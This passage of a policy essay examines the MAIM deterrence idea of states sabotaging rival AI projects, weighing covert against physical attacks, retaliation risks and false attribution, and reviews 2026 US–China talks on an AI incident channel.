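Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks to physical ones partly because a cyberattack can disrupt a project with little diplomatic fallout. Secret sabotage is also much less likely to set a legal precedent, since the state responsible makes no legal claim.

MAIM reduces that advantage because it works only if rivals know a state is ready to sabotage them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want that readiness to be common knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat can deter even when nobody can prove who carried out a particular attack. A government could therefore announce the policy while denying every operation, but its rivals could then cite the policy when their own sabotage came to light.

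Secrecy also does little to prevent retaliation in kind. Borland knows that its AI project has failed and can guess that Averna was responsible. It may hesitate to launch missiles on a suspicion, but covertly sabotaging Averna's project is cheap and just as deniable. If a physical attack carries a 30 percent chance of retaliation costing $500 billion, the expected cost is $150 billion. Covert sabotage might carry a 60 percent chance of retaliation costing $20 billion, for an expected cost of $12 billion. Averna would suffer retaliation more often but lose much less each time, so both sides might come to sabotage each other routinely without ever defending it in public.

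Some recent evidence suggests that states answer attacks on data centres in kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Ukraine's strikes on three Yandex sites in October 2026 as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. But the two countries were already at war, so the strikes are better evidence of how a victim might retaliate than of whether a rival would retaliate in peacetime.

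False alarms are a further danger, because AI training can go wrong without sabotage. Once both sides expect interference, a government whose project fails may blame its rival and retaliate for sabotage that never happened. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attribution even harder, since it could imitate another country's methods.

### What governments have said

Neither the United States nor China appears to have claimed a right to attack a rival's AI projects, or to have promised not to. Iran has threatened American-linked data centres, but as retaliation for any further American attack rather than to stop dangerous AI. The 2018 posture review that Wildeford and Delaney cite concerned damaging cyberattacks in general. Other states therefore have no official version of MAIM to accept or reject, and the legal claim is made mainly in researchers' essays.

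After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments confirmed that they would start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the leaders met again in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which said that the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version kept the word AI. Neither quoted passage mentions attacks on data centres.

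VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to be used when, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into computer systems in the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would also include deliberate attacks that use AI. The US and China still had to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. None of these specialists described a channel for attacks on AI projects, but it might help there too. If Averna's project failed, its government could ask Borland whether it was responsible before retaliating, although a denial would help only to the extent that Averna believed it.

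On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen, timed around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about their differences. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. A promise not to strike each other's data centres would go well beyond those results, and each side would first have to be willing to give up that option.
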